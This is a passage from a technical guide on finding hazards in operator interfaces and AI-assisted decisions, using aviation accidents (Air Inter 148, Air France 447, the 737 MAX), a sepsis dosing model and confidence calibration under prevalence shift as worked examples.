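The analyst starts by drawing the path from the model's output to the operator's action, with a box for each step and an arrow for each thing that passes between steps. The analyst labels each arrow with the unit, the maximum age of the information, and what the display shows if nothing arrives. The drawing should include the other displays and alarms the operator uses at the same time, because two correct indications can still disagree. People who do the job should check the drawing, since daily practice often differs from the written procedure.

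Three methods can produce a list of hazards from this drawing. Guide words suit single displayed items, and System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA) suits the loop between an operator's actions and the feedback that follows. A newer method, published in December 2025, examines each exchange between person and machine in both directions.

### Guide words for each displayed item

A guide word is a prompt to imagine one way something could go wrong. Chemical engineers developed the technique, called HAZOP (hazard and operability analysis), to study flows through a plant. Jia's doctoral thesis at the University of York, *Embracing Machine Learning in Safety Assurance in Healthcare* (2021), uses SHARD, an adaptation for software. Its guide words cover information that is missing, unwanted, early, late or incorrect. For each one, the team decides whether the deviation could occur in this design,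 what harm could follow, and how to prevent or limit it.

"Incorrect" is too broad a category for display hazards, because even a correct number can mislead. More useful categories are "missing", "late", "stale", "wrong unit", "wrong mode", "contradictory" and "too many". The table applies them to an imagined screen that recommends doses of a vasopressor, a drug that raises blood pressure, to an intensive-care doctor.

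| Guide word | What could happen | How it could mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Missing | A blood test is absent, so no recommendation appears | The doctor takes the blank space to mean "no change" |
| Late | The recommendation appears after a nurse has already raised the dose | The doctor orders the same increase again |
| Stale | The screen still shows the recommendation from four hours ago | The doctor follows advice that predates a fall in blood pressure |
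| Wrong unit | The screen uses micrograms per kilogram per minute, but the pump uses micrograms per minute | A nurse who copies the number gives a 70 kg patient one-seventieth of the dose |
| Wrong mode | The number is a change in dose, not the total | The doctor sets the total dose to the size of the change |
| Contradictory | The screen recommends an increase while a monitor warns of high blood pressure | The doctor trusts whichever display is easier to read |
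| Too many | Several recommendations and alarms appear together | The doctor misses the urgent one |

The method takes few resources, and a team can begin as soon as it has a sketch of the screen. But because the team looks at one item at a time, it can easily miss a hazard that depends on a sequence of events or on what the operator already believes.

### STPA and the operator's mental model

STPA comes from the work of Nancy Leveson, who treats safety as a problem of control. A controller acts on a process, receives feedback about it and keeps a model of the process's current state. The controller can be a computer or a person, and a person's model is a mental one.

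Dobbe (2022), in *System Safety and Artificial Intelligence*, applies Leveson's ideas to AI and sets out four conditions for control. The controller needs a goal that includes the safety constraints, a way to affect the system, a way to observe its state, and a model of how it behaves. People who work with an AI system also need a model of how it behaves. Accidents often occur when the controller's model does not match the real process. For example, a pilot who believes the aircraft is flying too fast may raise the nose to slow down, which would be disastrous if it were flying too slowly.

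An STPA team first names the losses it wants to prevent and the hazards that could lead to them. It then draws the control structure, including every action and piece of feedback. For each action, the team looks for situations in which the controller could make one of the four errors that Dobbe lists: taking an unsafe action, failing to take a necessary one, acting at the wrong time, or stopping too late or too soon. Finally, it works out why the controller might make each error, for instance because feedback is missing or misleading, or because the controller's model of the process is wrong.

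This last step makes STPA well suited to interface hazards, because the team has to explain why a competent pilot would choose the wrong action instead of simply writing "pilot error". The analysis takes time and expertise, since a system with many controllers produces a very large number of scenarios.

### Failures in both directions

*Left shifting analysis of Human-Autonomous Team interactions to analyse risks of autonomy* (Larwood, Sutton and Cockburn, 2025) proposes a method for analysing risks when people work closely with autonomous systems. The person and the machine each repeat a cycle of observing, interpreting, deciding and acting. The analyst draws the two cycles side by side and marks every point where one passes something to the other. The analyst then applies a general list of failures to each exchange, adapts those failures to the application, and traces their causes and effects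 through the drawing.

When the machine gives information to a person, the analyst considers whether the person will use the output as the designer intended, use it for something else, or ignore it. The analyst also considers how accurate the machine is, what patterns its errors follow, and whether the same input always produces the same output. Finally, the analyst considers how much small changes in the input affect the output, whether and how the machine reports uncertainty, and how well it performs near the limits of the conditions it was designed for.

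Larwood and colleagues illustrate these hazards with an invented air traffic control system that recommends a new landing order when an aircraft asks to land unexpectedly. The recommended order may change too often for the controller to use, or take too long to understand. After a few such experiences, the controller may ignore the system or accept its recommendations without understanding them.

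The questions about the machine are a useful addition for learned models, which can be inconsistent or oversensitive in ways that conventional display software usually isn't. But the evidence for the method is still thin. Larwood and colleagues do not test whether it finds hazards that other methods miss, and they describe it as neither exhaustive nor a replacement for established safety and human-factors analysis. Their sample table gives specific failures only for information going from the machine to the controller, so it gives a team less help with commands from the controller to the machine.

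### Air Inter 148: two quantities in one window

Two aircraft accidents, both involving conventional automation, show what each method could have contributed.

On the evening of 20 January 1992, an Air Inter Airbus A320 flew into a mountain on its approach to Strasbourg, killing 87 of the 96 people on board. According to the Ministry of Transport and Tourism's *Official Report into the accident on 20 January 1992 near Mont Sainte-Odile* (1993), the crew had prepared for one approach but switched late to another when the controller warned of a delay.

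The captain of an Air Inter A320 near Strasbourg briefed a descent angle of 3.3 degrees, but the aircraft descended at 3,300 feet per minute. The normal rate would have been about 800, according to *The Air Inter A320 Accident near Strasbourg*, an account from RVS, a German computing research group. The aircraft hit a mountain about 45 seconds later at 2,620 feet, where it should have been at 4,300.

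Pilots set descent angle and descent rate with the same knob on the autopilot panel and read them in the same window. A push-button switched between the two modes. According to the FAA's *Airbus A320-111*, an angle of 3.3 degrees appeared as "-3.3" and a rate of 3,300 feet per minute as "-33". The active mode also appeared near the digits and on each pilot's main flight display.

The investigators thought it "quite probable" that the crew had misunderstood the mode or entered the wrong value, and "very improbable" that the panel had malfunctioned. They could not prove either. Seven weeks earlier, the captain had reported that another A320 had started to descend at 5,000 feet per minute under autopilot, and the airline and manufacturer never found a definite explanation. Mode confusion therefore remains the leading hypothesis. The Aviation Safety Network, an online accident database, quotes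 the commission's conclusion that the design of the vertical-mode controls could have contributed, despite the possibility of a panel failure.

Analysts using guide words would probably have found this hazard before the accident. Applying "wrong mode" to the window means working out what a pilot would see after entering the right digits in the wrong mode, which is a number that differs from the intended one by a decimal point. An inspector who checked compliance only by asking whether a mode indication existed would have found nothing wrong. A European special condition for autopilots required an indication of the active mode and did not accept the position of the selector button as one, and the A320 displayed its mode in two places.

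STPA would also have led analysts to ask why two pilots might fail to correct a steep descent for 45 seconds. Both were concentrating on lining up with the runway, and they omitted several required call-outs. The aircraft also had no ground proximity warning system, so the crew had to notice the descent from their ordinary instruments. French rules did not require such a system, and Air Inter had initially decided against it after trials produced many nuisance alarms. The airline had begun buying the equipment for its A320s but had not yet installed it.

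An analyst using the method of Larwood and colleagues would mark the pilot's setting as an exchange from person to machine and ask whether the autopilot had received what the pilot meant. That is the right question, but the analyst would still need something like the "wrong mode" prompt to identify the particular confusion.

After the accident, the display was changed to show "-3300" for the same descent rate. This made the two values much harder to confuse, though a pilot could still turn the shared knob in the wrong mode.

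### Air France 447: a warning that returned at the wrong moment

On 1 June 2009, an Air France Airbus A330 flying from Rio de Janeiro to Paris stalled at high altitude and fell into the Atlantic, killing all 228 people on board. The BEA, the French accident investigation authority, concluded in its *Final Report On the accident on 1st June 2009* (2012) that ice crystals had probably blocked the probes that measure airspeed. The speed readings became inconsistent, the autopilot disconnected, and the flight controls switched to a mode without their usual protection against stalling. The pilot flying raised the nose, and the aircraft climbed, slowed and stalled.

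A wing stalls when its angle of attack, the angle at which it meets the air, is too steep. The A330's stall warning, a synthetic voice repeating "stall", depends on sensors that measure this angle. The sensors need enough airflow to work, so when all three measured airspeeds are below 60 knots, the aircraft's computers reject the sensors' readings and the warning stops. The designers chose this rule to prevent false warnings.

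The component followed its logic throughout the accident, but the rule made the feedback misleading. With the aircraft deep in the stall and its nose high, the measured speed fell below 60 knots and the warning stopped. When the pilot lowered the nose, which was the correct action, the readings became valid again and the warning returned. At least twice, the pilot appears to have reacted by raising the nose, and the warning stopped again.

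This reversal did not cause the stall. The stall warning had already sounded continuously for 54 seconds, and neither pilot had mentioned it. The BEA considers that it was doubtless too late to recover by the time the warning became intermittent. But low measured speeds had also shortened an earlier warning, just after the autopilot disconnected, when the aircraft was still flying well above 60 knots. Such brief warnings can seem false, and the BEA lists them among the possible reasons the crew disregarded the longer one.

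Other parts of the cockpit made the warning harder to recognise or believe. The flight director, a pair of bars that guide the pilot's control of the aircraft, had disappeared and returned by itself. Its bars indicated a climb just before the long stall warning began. An altitude alert had sounded for 34 of the previous 46 seconds. The marker for the stall-warning speed had vanished from the speed display, and the pilots had no display of the angle of attack, so no specific visual signal confirmed the spoken warning.

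A team using guide words would have found several of these problems. "Missing" leads to the 60-knot rule, "contradictory" to the flight director, and "too many" to the altitude alert. The team might still have dismissed the 60-knot rule, because an airliner in flight should never be that slow. To see the danger, the team would have had to notice that ice could both disconnect the autopilot and interfere with the stall warning when the pilots needed it.

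The reversal is easier to find with STPA. The team would take the action "lower the nose" and look for reasons a pilot might stop too soon. One reason is that the warning starts again as the action begins to work. Even so, the team would have to consider an aircraft already far outside its normal flight conditions.

Two of Larwood and colleagues' questions, about sensitivity to small changes and about behaviour beyond the design limits, lead to the same 60-knot threshold. For signals that flip back and forth around a threshold, Larwood and colleagues suggest hysteresis, which means using different levels for switching on and off. A stall warning, for example, could continue until valid readings showed that the angle of attack was safe again. The BEA suggests that a permanently active warning might help in some conditions, but designers would have to make sure it did not cause false alarms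 during taxiing or after landing.

### A sepsis model that recommended sharp changes in dose

Jia adapted a published machine-learning model that recommends fluids and vasopressor doses for patients with sepsis, a life-threatening response to infection, and designed a clinical workflow around it. In this workflow, the doctor chooses a dose, sees the model's recommendation and makes a final decision, and then a nurse gives the drug. Because the doctor chooses first, researchers could later count how often the model's advice changed a correct decision to a wrong one. Jia tested the model on past patient records, not in live care.

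Two safety engineers, an intensive-care consultant and two machine-learning engineers applied the SHARD guide words to the workflow. They identified six hazards in giving the vasopressor, including a missed dose, the wrong drug and a sudden change between consecutive doses. A sudden drop in dose can cause dangerously low blood pressure, and a sudden rise can cause high blood pressure or an irregular heartbeat. Checking each dose on its own would not reveal this hazard, because each may be reasonable for some patient and only the change between them is dangerous.

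The team then worked backwards from the sudden change and listed 19 possible causes. Some had nothing to do with the model, such as a kinked line or a nurse's calculation error. Others, such as a wrong unit or another patient's test results, could corrupt its input. Five were in the model's design and training. The cause most relevant to the interface was the model recommending a sharp change and the doctor accepting it, perhaps because of automation bias.

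Jia organises these causes in two linked bow-tie diagrams. A bow-tie has one unwanted event in the middle, called the top event, with its causes on the left and its consequences on the right. The barriers between them are groups of controls that make the event less likely or reduce the harm.

In one diagram, the top event is that the model recommends a sharp change in dose. Its causes are the five problems in the model's design and training, and its barriers include design choices and evaluation. The same event is a cause in the other diagram, where the top event is that the patient receives that change. The controls there are mostly outside the model, such as an alarm on the infusion pump or a nurse who questions a worrying dose.

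The diagrams help an assessor see where protection depends on people, but the number of barriers is weak evidence of their strength. A nurse may be reluctant to question a dose that both the doctor and the software support, and then two barriers fail together. Another barrier is an explanation of the model, which ranks the patient data that most influence its recommendations. But this ranking covers whether the model recommends a vasopressor, not the dose, so it would not help a doctor notice a sharp change in dose.

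The analysis also produced a requirement that sudden changes in the recommended dose be close to clinicians' practice. Jia defined a large change as more than 0.75 micrograms per kilogram per minute between consecutive steps, four hours apart, and checked the records of 2,160 patients. The original model recommended such a change for more than a third of them.

To reduce these jumps, Jia gave the model the change from the previous dose as an additional input. Jia also added a penalty to the cost function, the quantity that training tries to minimise:

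penalty = λ × max(|change in dose| − 0.75, 0)

The penalty is zero for changes up to 0.75 and grows with any excess, and λ sets its weight. The table shows the effect on the test patients. The estimated reward is based mainly on 90-day survival and changes in organ function, and higher is better.

| Source of the doses | Patients with a large change | Estimated reward |
|---|---|---|
| Clinicians | 60 (3%) | 7.16 |
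| Original model | 756 (35%) | 10.9 |
| Modified model | 170 (8%) | 8.07 |

The modified model recommended large changes for 77.5% fewer patients than the original, but it also lost about three-quarters of the original's estimated advantage over the clinicians. It is unclear how much of that advantage was real, because Jia calculated the models' rewards in a simulation based on past records. Still, the comparison shows that a safety requirement can reduce a model's performance, and that developers should measure the reduction.

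Jia considers the requirement met, although the modified model's rate is still almost three times the clinicians'. "Close to clinicians' practice" has no numerical limit, so another assessor could reasonably disagree.

The 0.75 threshold also covers fewer jumps than it seems to. The model chooses among five dose bands, and Jia represents each band by its median. A jump from zero to the highest band is 0.786 and counts as large. A jump from the lowest non-zero band to the highest is 0.746, so it is neither penalized nor counted, though the difference between the two jumps is medically trivial. A screen that showed the previous dose next to the new one and highlighted the change would help the doctor notice both jumps.

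### Possibilities without frequencies

All three methods list things that could happen. A "wrong mode" entry looks the same whether pilots make the mistake once in a thousand approaches or once in ten million. Teams usually add a severity rating, as Jia's team did, but it doesn't measure how often the mistake happens.

Some safety engineers do not see this as a serious weakness. Dobbe, following Leveson, argues that probability estimates can hide dangerous scenarios inside a single number, and that it is better to design constraints that keep the system out of hazardous states. This argument is convincing when the remedy has few drawbacks, as with two extra zeros on the A320 display. It is less helpful in the sepsis case, where a stricter limit on dose changes may reduce the benefit of treatment and developers need to know how often doctors would accept a dangerous recommendation.

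The lists also depend on who writes them. Xiao, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *InSight-R*, argue that using expert judgement to identify human failures in nuclear control rooms is subjective and hard to reproduce. They instead record operators in a simulator and look for interface steps where people often make mistakes or take unusually long. This method needs an interface that already works well enough to test, and it measures only the scenarios that the operators go through. A rare combination such as iced probes and a deep stall would appear only if someone had thought to include it.

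Even a listed hazard can get the wrong rating. Before the Air France accident, the safety analysis included the total loss of airspeed information and rated it "major", on the assumption that pilots would quickly recognise it and follow the procedure. Crews in earlier incidents had repeatedly failed to apply that procedure, and some had treated stall warnings as false. The BEA concluded that the accident did not support the rating's assumptions about pilots, and that confirming the rating would require further work on experience from actual flights.

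## Testing what the safety analysis assumes about operators

The "major" rating for a total loss of airspeed information on the A330 depended on an assumption about how pilots would respond. Such assumptions affect the engineering because regulators decide how often a failure may happen based on its severity. If analysts expect the crew to catch a fault, they rate it as less severe, and regulators then allow the component behind it to fail more often.

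### How an assumption relaxes a requirement

Aircraft manufacturers start with a functional hazard assessment, which lists the ways each function could fail and the effects on the aircraft, its crew and its passengers. In *System Design and Analysis* (2024), the FAA defines four classes of failure that affect safety, each with a limit on its average probability.

| Class | Typical effect | Limit per flight hour |
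|---|---|---|
| Minor | Slightly smaller safety margins or slightly more work for the crew | 1 in 1,000 |
| Major | Significantly smaller margins or significantly more work | 1 in 100,000 |
| Hazardous | Work so heavy that the crew may perform tasks inaccurately or incompletely, or a few serious injuries or deaths | 1 in 10 million |
| Catastrophic | Two or more deaths, usually with the loss of the aircraft | 1 in 1 billion |

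The limits are orders of magnitude. The limit for catastrophic failures goes back to British work on Concorde, when officials estimated about one severe accident per million flight hours and attributed a tenth of them to aircraft systems. They divided the resulting rate of 1 in 10 million equally among an assumed 100 catastrophic failure conditions, which gave each a limit of one in a billion per flight hour. A single fault must also never cause a catastrophic failure, however unlikely the fault is.

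If a fault pushes an aircraft's nose down and nobody reacts, the aircraft crashes, so the failure is classed as catastrophic. If the analysts assume that the crew will promptly stop the movement, the only effect is extra work for them, so the failure is classed as major. The limit on its probability is then 10,000 times less strict, and the rule that no single fault may cause it no longer applies. The manufacturer may also be able to rely on a design review and the service history of similar equipment instead of a detailed safety analysis.

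Now suppose that this fault occurs once in 100,000 flight hours, and that crews mishandle it once in 100 times:

P(catastrophe) = P(fault) × P(crew mishandles it) = 1/100,000 × 1/100 = 1/10,000,000

The result is one catastrophe in 10 million flight hours, a hundred times the usual limit of one in a billion, even though the component meets its own requirement. The rate would stay within the limit only if crews mishandled the fault no more than once in 10,000 times.

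A real safety analysis would not normally include this multiplication, because the FAA does not consider it feasible to calculate the probability of crew error. Specialists instead judge whether the crew will recognise the failure and can respond without excessive workload. If they decide both are true, the analysis assumes the response succeeds, which in effect replaces the 1 in 100 with zero. The FAA allows this assumption but warns that crew action should not substitute for appropriate design.

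Requirements for learned models can depend on the same kind of credit, as they did for Pai's runway alert.

### The 737 MAX certification

On 29 October 2018, Lion Air flight 610, a Boeing 737 MAX 8, crashed into the Java Sea shortly after take-off from Jakarta, killing all 189 people on board. On 10 March 2019, Ethiopian Airlines flight 302, another 737 MAX 8, crashed shortly after leaving Addis Ababa, killing all 157. In both accidents, a faulty sensor reading activated the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS), a flight-control function that used conventional software, not machine learning.

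Boeing added MCAS because the MAX's larger engines tended to push the nose up when the angle of attack was already high. MCAS lowered the nose by moving the horizontal stabilizer, the small wing at the tail. It activated when a pilot was flying manually with the flaps retracted and the measured angle of attack exceeded a threshold. The aircraft had two angle-of-attack sensors, but a high reading from one was enough to activate MCAS. Pilots could stop or reverse the movement with the trim switches on their control wheels. If the reading stayed high, MCAS moved the stabilizer again five seconds later.

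In *Assumptions Used in the Safety Assessment Process* (2019), the US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) lists four assumptions that Boeing made about pilots:

- They readily recognise a movement they did not command, and can counter it by using the flight controls in the normal way, without a specific procedure.
- They can do so without exceptional skill or strength.
- They act immediately to reduce any increased force on the controls, by re-trimming the aircraft or changing its configuration or flight conditions.
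- They follow the emergency procedures that their training has taught them to perform from memory.

Boeing used these assumptions for flight controls on all its models, and they were consistent with FAA regulations and guidance. The company concluded that pilots would notice the trim wheel turning, the flight path changing or the control column becoming heavier. It expected them to identify continued movement as a runaway stabilizer and follow the procedure for it, which includes setting two switches to CUTOUT to disconnect the electric trim. Boeing therefore classed an unwanted MCAS activation in normal flight as "major". It kept this rating in 2016, after revising MCAS for low speeds and having pilots assess the hazard again in a simulator.

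To test pilots' responses, Boeing made the simulator's stabilizer move at the rate and for the duration that MCAS would command. The pilots saw the trim wheel turn and the nose drop, and felt the column become heavier. Boeing told the NTSB that it was evaluating how pilots responded to the movement, regardless of its cause.

The cause mattered, however, because the aircraft's other systems also used the sensor's readings. A false high angle of attack set off the stick shaker, which vibrates the control column to warn of a stall. It also produced alerts that the captain's airspeed and altitude readings disagreed with the first officer's. Boeing's test included none of these warnings, so the pilots in the simulator had a much simpler problem to diagnose than an airline crew would.

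### What three crews saw and did

The flight recorders captured the same failure on three flights, including the Lion Air aircraft's previous flight, which had a different crew. All three crews received the stick shaker and both disagreement alerts, and the Ethiopian crew also received a Master Caution.

On the earlier Lion Air flight, the crew countered several MCAS movements before noticing that the aircraft was trimming itself nose-down. The captain set the switches to CUTOUT, moved them back to normal, saw the problem return almost immediately, and set them to CUTOUT again. The crew performed the checklists for unreliable airspeed, altitude disagreement and a runaway stabilizer, and flew the rest of the way with manual trim.

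On flight 610, the first officer asked air traffic control to confirm the aircraft's altitude and later its speed. MCAS activated more than 20 times in the last six minutes. The crew responded each time with the trim switches but did not fully counter the last few movements.

On flight 302, the first MCAS movement lasted nine seconds. The captain began to trim against it about 12 seconds after it started, but may have noticed it and pulled on the column earlier. After a second movement, the crew discussed the CUTOUT switches and apparently used them, as the procedure required. The aircraft was still out of trim, so the pilots had to keep pulling to hold it level. About half a minute before impact, the recorder showed electric trim working again, apparently because someone had moved the switches back, and MCAS then activated once more.

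Four months before that flight, the FAA had ordered a revised procedure that described the signs of a faulty sensor and told pilots to leave the switches at CUTOUT. A clearer written procedure evidently did not guarantee that pilots would respond as Boeing had assumed.

The first assumption was partly right. All three crews noticed that something was pushing the nose down and opposed it, but they had much more trouble identifying the failure. MCAS moved the stabilizer in bursts, whereas Boeing had expected pilots to recognise a continuous movement. The FAA (2020) found that repeated MCAS commands could also put the aircraft so far out of trim that the crew could not counter them with the column alone.

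The NTSB concluded from preliminary accident reports that Boeing had not adequately considered how several simultaneous alerts would affect pilots' responses. It noted that training, experience and other factors also influence how people respond. Maintenance also contributed to the Lion Air accident. Indonesian investigators found that the aircraft's replacement sensor had come back from an earlier repair miscalibrated and that nobody had detected the error.

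Another alert could have pointed pilots towards the common cause. Boeing intended every MAX to display "AOA DISAGREE" when the two angle-of-attack sensors gave different readings, but according to the FAA, the alert worked only if the airline had bought an optional angle-of-attack indicator. On other aircraft, pilots saw the consequences without being told that the sensors disagreed. The alert might have helped them connect those consequences, but it would also have been one more message to read in an emergency. Only a test with every alert present could have shown which effect was stronger.

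### Turning an assumption into a test

FAA guidance calls for three checks before a manufacturer takes credit for crew action: that the system provides the indication, that the crew will recognise it, and that the crew can reasonably be expected to complete the action in time. The missing AOA DISAGREE alert would have failed the first check on many aircraft. For the other two, an analyst needs a statement specific enough to be proved wrong.

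| Assumption | Testable statement |
|---|---|
| Pilots recognise an unwanted MCAS activation | When one sensor fails high after take-off, an airline crew that is not expecting it sets both switches to CUTOUT within 10 seconds and leaves them there |
| Pilots respond to the runway alert | A crew busy with a changed taxi route starts braking within three seconds of the alert |
| Radiologists notice a missing analysis | When the software skips an X-ray, a radiologist working through a normal list notices before signing the report |

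The ten seconds in the first row is only an illustration. Engineers should set the real limit by calculating how long the aircraft remains recoverable if the crew does nothing or first does the wrong thing, rather than by using a standard reaction time. FAA guidance for test flights allows one second to recognise a malfunction and one to three seconds to react, and manufacturers seem to have used the resulting four seconds as a design assumption. *Boeing 737 MAX Related Reports & Recommendations* (General Aviation Manufacturers Association, 2023) discusses an international review of the MAX's certification that criticised this practice. A test pilot knows which malfunction is coming and how to respond, while an airline pilot on a routine flight has no such warning. The review found no studies that supported the FAA's times. In several FAA studies, private and other general aviation pilots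 took many seconds, and sometimes minutes, to recognise and respond to a malfunction. A NASA study of airline pilots also found much longer times than the guidance allows, even for events the pilots expected.

The people in the test should be typical users. In *Role and Selection of Pilots for Scenario-Based Human Factors Evaluations & Tests* (2025), GAMA recommends including some pilots with little more than the minimum experience for the aircraft and some with over 3,000 flight hours. Where possible, the pilots should come from two or three regions or language backgrounds. Both members of a crew should work for the same airline, so that differences in company procedures do not distort the result. Pilots who helped design the system or write the test should not take part. Participants need enough training on the equipment to rule out unfamiliarity as the reason for a poor result, but the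 training should not dwell on one alert, or crews will expect it.

GAMA represents manufacturers, and its guide makes allowances for cost. A company's own pilots may stand in for airline pilots if they have flown for an airline and the regulator agrees. An assessor should therefore ask who the participants were and what they knew beforehand.

The simplest way to reproduce all the alerts that a fault triggers at once is to introduce the fault where it would really start. If Boeing had fed a false reading into the simulated angle-of-attack sensor, a faithful simulator would have produced the stick shaker and the disagreement alerts along with the stabilizer movement. A hospital can similarly send an X-ray with an incomplete file header through a copy of its archive and viewer. A mock-up of the final screen would show only the effects that the test team had thought of.

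Before the first run, the team also has to define what counts as a failure, such as a late response or a correct response after a hint, and how many failures it will accept. The earlier Lion Air crew kept control and landed safely, so an evaluator who had set no time limit could have counted that flight as a success. Without criteria set in advance, a team can also dismiss a slow crew as unrepresentative. In a test with a handful of crews, one failure should be enough to withdraw the assumption.

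If the test fails, the analysts have to reclassify the hazard on the assumption that the crew responds late or not at all. The MCAS hazard would then have been classified as "catastrophic", and a design that one faulty sensor could activate would have been unacceptable whatever the sensor's failure rate. After a failed test, the designers could improve the alerts or the training and test again with new crews, or change the system so that it no longer needs a quick response.

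For the MAX, the FAA chose changes so that safe flight no longer depends on how quickly pilots begin an emergency procedure. MCAS now compares both angle-of-attack sensors, activates only once each time the angle becomes high, and stops before the stabilizer moves too far for the pilots to keep control with the column. The review also found another stabilizer failure that required timely action from the pilots. Although this failure was extremely remote, Boeing added a monitor that detects the wrong commands and shuts them off. Pilots also received new training and eight new or revised emergency procedures.

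### What regulators have changed

The weakness was known long before the MAX. A 2002 study by the FAA and industry concluded that engineers had no method for estimating how likely human error was with a particular design. In a 2006 report on certification, the NTSB expressed concern that some assessments of safety-critical systems left out failures in the interaction between people and systems.

In September 2019, the NTSB (2019) sent the FAA seven recommendations:

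1. Require Boeing to re-examine the 737 MAX assessments that assumed immediate and correct pilot action, consider all possible alerts, and improve the design, procedures or training where necessary.
2. Require the same for all other US-certified transport aircraft.
3. Tell foreign regulators about the second recommendation and encourage them to consider it.
4. Develop robust methods for validating assumptions about how pilots recognise and respond to failures.
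5. Build those methods into regulations and guidance, and re-examine the assumptions that existing guidance permits.
6. Develop design standards for diagnostic tools that show pilots more clearly what has failed and what to do first.
7. Require such tools on transport aircraft.

Indonesia's final report on Lion Air flight 610 repeated all seven of the NTSB's safety recommendations and added 25 more, NTSB chairman Sumwalt (2019) told the US Senate in *Aviation Safety and the Future of Boeing's 737 MAX*.

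Congress responded with the Aircraft Certification, Safety, and Accountability Act of 2020. The Act ordered an expert review of the assumptions that manufacturers and the FAA make about pilots, including how pilots respond to conflicting alerts. It also required the FAA to ensure that manufacturers' operational evaluations include airline pilots with varying levels of experience. For modified versions of existing aircraft, such as the MAX, it called for regulations requiring a safety assessment, using realistic pilot response times, of each significant change.

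The Act's strongest provision on response times, in *Title 49* of the U.S. Code, bars the FAA from certifying a new or modified airliner unless the manufacturer has shown that its assumed response times are realistic. The manufacturer must base them on tests, analysis or another technical method, and take account of the scientific consensus. The ban begins only the day after the FAA issues regulations that follow from the expert review, so an assessor should check whether those regulations exist before citing it as binding.

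The FAA (2021) committed to addressing all the recommendations from expert reviews of the MAX. Its main change to the general rules, *System Safety Assessments* (August 2024), deals largely with hidden failures and consistent standards across aircraft systems. The FAA lists four earlier NTSB recommendations that the rule addresses, but none of the seven from 2019.

The guidance published with the rule contains the three checks on crew action and is more relevant to operator assumptions. The FAA says the guidance also carries out an instruction from Congress to emphasise clear documentation of failure modes and pilot response times. However, the guidance is voluntary and leaves much to specialists' judgement. They may need to confirm that judgement in a simulator or an aircraft, but only in complex situations.

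Manufacturers have started to supply the practical details. In 2023, GAMA reported that no guidance explained how to validate the crew assumptions in a functional hazard assessment, and recommended that industry develop a method. Its Flight Deck Human Factors Working Group published a method for predicting crew errors in December 2024 and the guide to choosing pilots a year later.

### Rare emergencies and small samples

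A fair objection to such tests is that nobody can test a rare emergency with enough people. GAMA recommends three to five crews. If five crews all respond correctly, the true failure rate could still be as high as 45%, at 95% confidence. Showing at the same confidence level that crews fail less than once in 100 times would take 299 independent runs without a failure. It would take about 30,000 to show the required rate of one in 10,000 calculated earlier.

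Simulator tests are also hard to make realistic. MITRE, which runs the FAA's federal research and development centre, points out that pilots perform differently in a simulator than in the real world, where they are under pressure to respond at a moment's notice. Pilots in a simulator also expect something to go wrong, so their response times may be shorter than they would be in flight. Putting the same crew through repeated failures doesn't solve the problem, because the crew gets tired and learns what to expect.

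Because of these limits, a small test can't prove that errors are rare, but it can show that an assumption is badly wrong. If half of all crews would respond too late, a test with five crews has a 97% chance of including at least one that does. The chance is much lower for rare errors, as in the FDA's usability tests. The two MAX accidents do not give a reliable failure rate, because investigators found the three flights by starting from the crashes. But they suggest that the response was difficult enough that a realistic test with a few crews would have had a good chance of exposing the problem.

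Measuring response times yields more information from a few runs than recording only pass or fail. If the limit is 20 seconds, five crews who all respond within four seconds provide more reassurance than five who take 18 or 19. The team can also interview each crew about what they thought was happening, which may reveal that a crew reached the right switch for the wrong reason.

The objection is strongest against claiming a precise probability of human error, but it does not justify assuming that the probability is zero. When a manufacturer cannot validate a critical assumption, the FAA advises adding conservatism to the analysis or the design, or showing that the conclusion holds across the range of uncertainty. In the earlier example, an analyst who could show only that the crew fails no more than one time in ten would have to show that the fault occurs no more than once in 100 million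 flight hours. If that is impossible, the design needs a second sensor or some other protection that works without the crew.

Airlines can add evidence that a simulator cannot provide. According to the FAA (2022), an expert committee recommended that manufacturers share the assumptions in their safety assessments with operators and use the operators' feedback to check them. After the earlier Lion Air flight, the captain told an engineer about the airspeed and altitude alerts and a warning light. If the airline had known that Boeing's assessment assumed pilots would respond immediately, it could have recognised the flight as evidence against that assumption, because the crew had gone through three checklists and used the CUTOUT switches twice.

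## Showing the model's confidence

A radiologist who notices a model's output in time can still give it too much or too little weight. To prevent this, many products show a confidence score, which developers try to calibrate. But calibration holds only for a particular population of cases, and the radiologist may work with a different one. Even when the score is right, the radiologist may misunderstand it or act on it in a way the developer did not expect.

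### What 90% means in another clinic

Suppose developers test a model on 1,000 X-rays that show a condition and 1,000 that do not. The top score band contains 180 of the positive images and 20 of the negative ones. The developers label the band "90%" because 180 of its 200 images are positive, and the label is correct for this test set.

The band contains 18% of the positive images and 2% of the negative ones, so a positive image is nine times as likely as a negative one to fall in it (a likelihood ratio of 9). A clinic then uses the model on 10,000 patients, 100 of whom (1%) have the condition. If the same shares apply, the band will contain 18 patients with the condition and 198 of the 9,900 without it. Only 8.3% of these 216 patients have the condition, but the screen still shows "90%".

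The calculation is shorter in odds, the number of positive cases divided by the number of negative ones:

odds in the band = likelihood ratio × odds in the population

In the test set this gives odds of 9 × 1 = 9, or 90%. In the clinic it gives odds of 9 × 1/99 = 1/11, or one patient in 12. In an emergency department where 10% of patients have the condition, it gives odds of 9 × 1/9 = 1, or 50%. If a hospital uses one viewer in the clinic and the emergency department, no single percentage for the band is correct in both.

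This calculation corrects only for prevalence. It assumes that scores are distributed the same way in the clinic as in the test set, both among positive cases and among negative cases. The assumption fails if, for example, the test set's negative images came from healthy people while many of the clinic's patients have old scars that resemble the condition. If 4% of the clinic's negative images fall in the top band instead of 2%, the likelihood ratio drops to 4.5 and the correct figure is about 4%. Milder disease in the clinic could have a similar effect, because fewer positive images would reach the top band.

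Research often overlooks how such shifts affect algorithms in use, according to *Navigating prevalence shifts in image analysis algorithm deployment* (2025). One group that did test a correction is Nateghi Haredasht, Marshall and colleagues (2026), in *ARMD-Predict*. Their models estimate whether the bacteria causing an infection will resist an antibiotic, before the laboratory result is available. A hospital can enter its own resistance rate, and the software shifts each prediction:

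logit(p_local) = logit(p_model) − logit(π_train) + logit(π_local)

Here logit(p) is the natural logarithm of the odds, p/(1 − p). π_train is the prevalence in the training data, and π_local is the prevalence at the hospital. The formula is the same odds calculation in logarithms, and with 0.9, 0.5 and 0.01 it again gives 8.3%.

To test the correction, Nateghi Haredasht and colleagues trained models on three of four US medical centres and applied them to the fourth. They measured expected calibration error, which is the average gap between predicted probabilities and observed frequencies across score bands, weighted by the number of predictions in each band. In five comparisons, prevalence at the new site differed from prevalence in the training data by at least 3 percentage points. The correction reduced the error in four of them, and the average error fell from 6.1 to 3.7 points.

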